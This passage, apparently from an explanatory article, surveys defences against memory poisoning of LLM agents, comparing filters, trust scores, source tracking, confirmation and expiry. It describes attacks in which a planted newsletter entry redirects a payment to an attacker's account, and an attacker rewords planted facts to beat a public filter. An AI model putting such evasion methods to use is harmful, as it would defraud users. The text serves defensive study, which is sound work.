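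MemGate can't distinguish a planted fact from a true one, because the agent has the same memory entry for Nadia and the burglar, and both ask the same question. If MemGate removes the entry, the agent loses a good reason to answer Nadia. The usefulness tests wouldn't detect this loss, because they measure whether the agent remembers facts and preferences, not whether it accepts a good reason for a risky request.

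MemGate also ranks memories without rejecting any, so a planted fact can still reach the prompt if few others compete with it. The study did not test an attacker who knew about the filter. The code is public, and such an attacker could train a copy and reword the planted fact until it scored well.

### What the other defences cost

Defences can act when the assistant writes an entry, when it retrieves one or when it acts on one, as *The Price of Safety* (2026) explains. Most of the measured costs concern checks on text before the assistant saves it. The table sets some of these beside MemGate:

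| Defence | Effect on attacks | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PromptArmor, a large model that screens incoming text | Caught 67.7% of poisoned texts | Flagged 1.0% of harmless texts |
| DataFilter, another screening model | Caught 23.0% | Flagged 53.3% |
| GPT-4o told to flag any possible risk, on patient questions | Caught 123 of 135 MINJA questions | Flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions |
| The same instruction, on shopping requests | Caught 53 of 135 | Flagged none of 50 |
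| Trust scores from GPT-4o-mini | Let no poisoned entries into memory | Let no entries in at all |
| Trust scores from Gemini 2.0 Flash | Let in 54 poisoned entries | Rejected 69 of 151 entries |
| MemGate, with OpenClaw and GPT-4o-mini | Lowered harmful answers from 16.8% to 4.4% | Raised median search time from 1.47 to 1.59 seconds |

PromptArmor looks like the best of the screening methods on average, but it is much less effective against attacks that resemble ordinary information, such as the sentence in Maria's newsletter. Dash and colleagues found that it caught only 42.5% of these attacks, compared with 84% of those with recognisable commands or repetition.

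Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues had a model rate the trustworthiness of each candidate entry, and the software saved only those with high ratings. Gemini gave all 54 poisoned entries a perfect score, so a second check at retrieval that used the same scores would have kept them all. The ratings also drew on the correct answers from the test data, which a real service wouldn't have.

A planted entry can do damage even if it contains no command and serves no particular goal. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) added plainly worded false statements to a memory until they made up 1.2% of its contents, and the memory lost two-thirds of its value. A screening system that caught 83% of indirect prompt injections rejected none of 360 such statements. Attack success rate alone would not measure this loss.

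### Recording where an entry came from

An entry's source may help identify it as planted when its wording does not. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a system that records which agent created each memory, how it arrived, how much the system trusted that agent at the time, and every later change. With this record, a company that discovered the false newsletter could find and delete everything that came from it.

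The record can also limit how much weight an entry gets. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) combines two ratings by taking the lower one:

trust = min(trust in the source, trust in the content)

If the newsletter scores 0.2 as a source and its confident wording scores 0.9, the entry gets 0.2. Averaging the two scores would give 0.55, which the attacker could raise by writing more convincingly.

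The source has to stay attached when an agent rewrites the text. Otherwise the assistant could summarise the newsletter in a note, and the bank account would then seem to come from the assistant. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites a proof by Louck that defences based on an entry's content or history can fail when text passes through summaries or trusted tools. Louck's alternative binds an entry's authority to its original source, and reportedly reduced attack success to zero.

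A cryptographic signature proves that an authorised component wrote a memory entry, but *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that an attacker who takes over such a component can sign false entries too.

Adding a bonus for trusted sources to the similarity score may not help either. Suppose the false newsletter scores 0.84, a useful web page scores 0.80, and an old note from Maria scores 0.70. A bonus of 0.05 for Maria's note leaves the order unchanged. A bonus of 0.2 puts her note first, but the false newsletter still ranks above the useful page because neither outside source gets the bonus. In the experiments of *Utility Under Attack*, such a bonus had no measurable benefit. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that stronger penalties can restore accuracy but can also exclude legitimate evidence from untrusted sources.

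A more promising rule would depend on what the assistant is about to do. The software could include an account number from a newsletter in a summary, but would not put it into a payment until Maria confirmed it. CaMeL applies rules like this within a task. A memory system would also have to preserve the labels between sessions.

None of this stops the burglar, because the record would correctly show that the user supplied the information about his locksmith training. At most, the record could lead the model to treat the training as only a claim.

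### Confirmation and expiry

None of these studies measured how often people would reject a poisoned entry if the assistant asked them to confirm it. Maria might well approve the new account number, since firms do change banks. She would be more likely to reject it if the assistant showed her that it came from a newsletter, and asked her just before she paid instead of when it saved the number.

Microsoft recommends that users look through their saved memories, delete any they don't recognise and clear the whole memory from time to time. This is easy to try, but users have to suspect a problem first, and clearing everything also removes the useful entries.

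Automatic expiry would limit how long a forgotten entry could do harm. A company that planted a recommendation through a summary button would lose its advantage after, say, 30 days, unless the user clicked another button. Dong and colleagues argue, without testing it, that expiry would not stop MINJA, because the attacker can plant his records just before the victim's question. A short lifetime would hinder the newsletter's attacker more, because he usually doesn't know when Maria will pay. It would also erase facts that stay important for years, such as an allergy, unless the software kept confirmed facts longer than unconfirmed ones.
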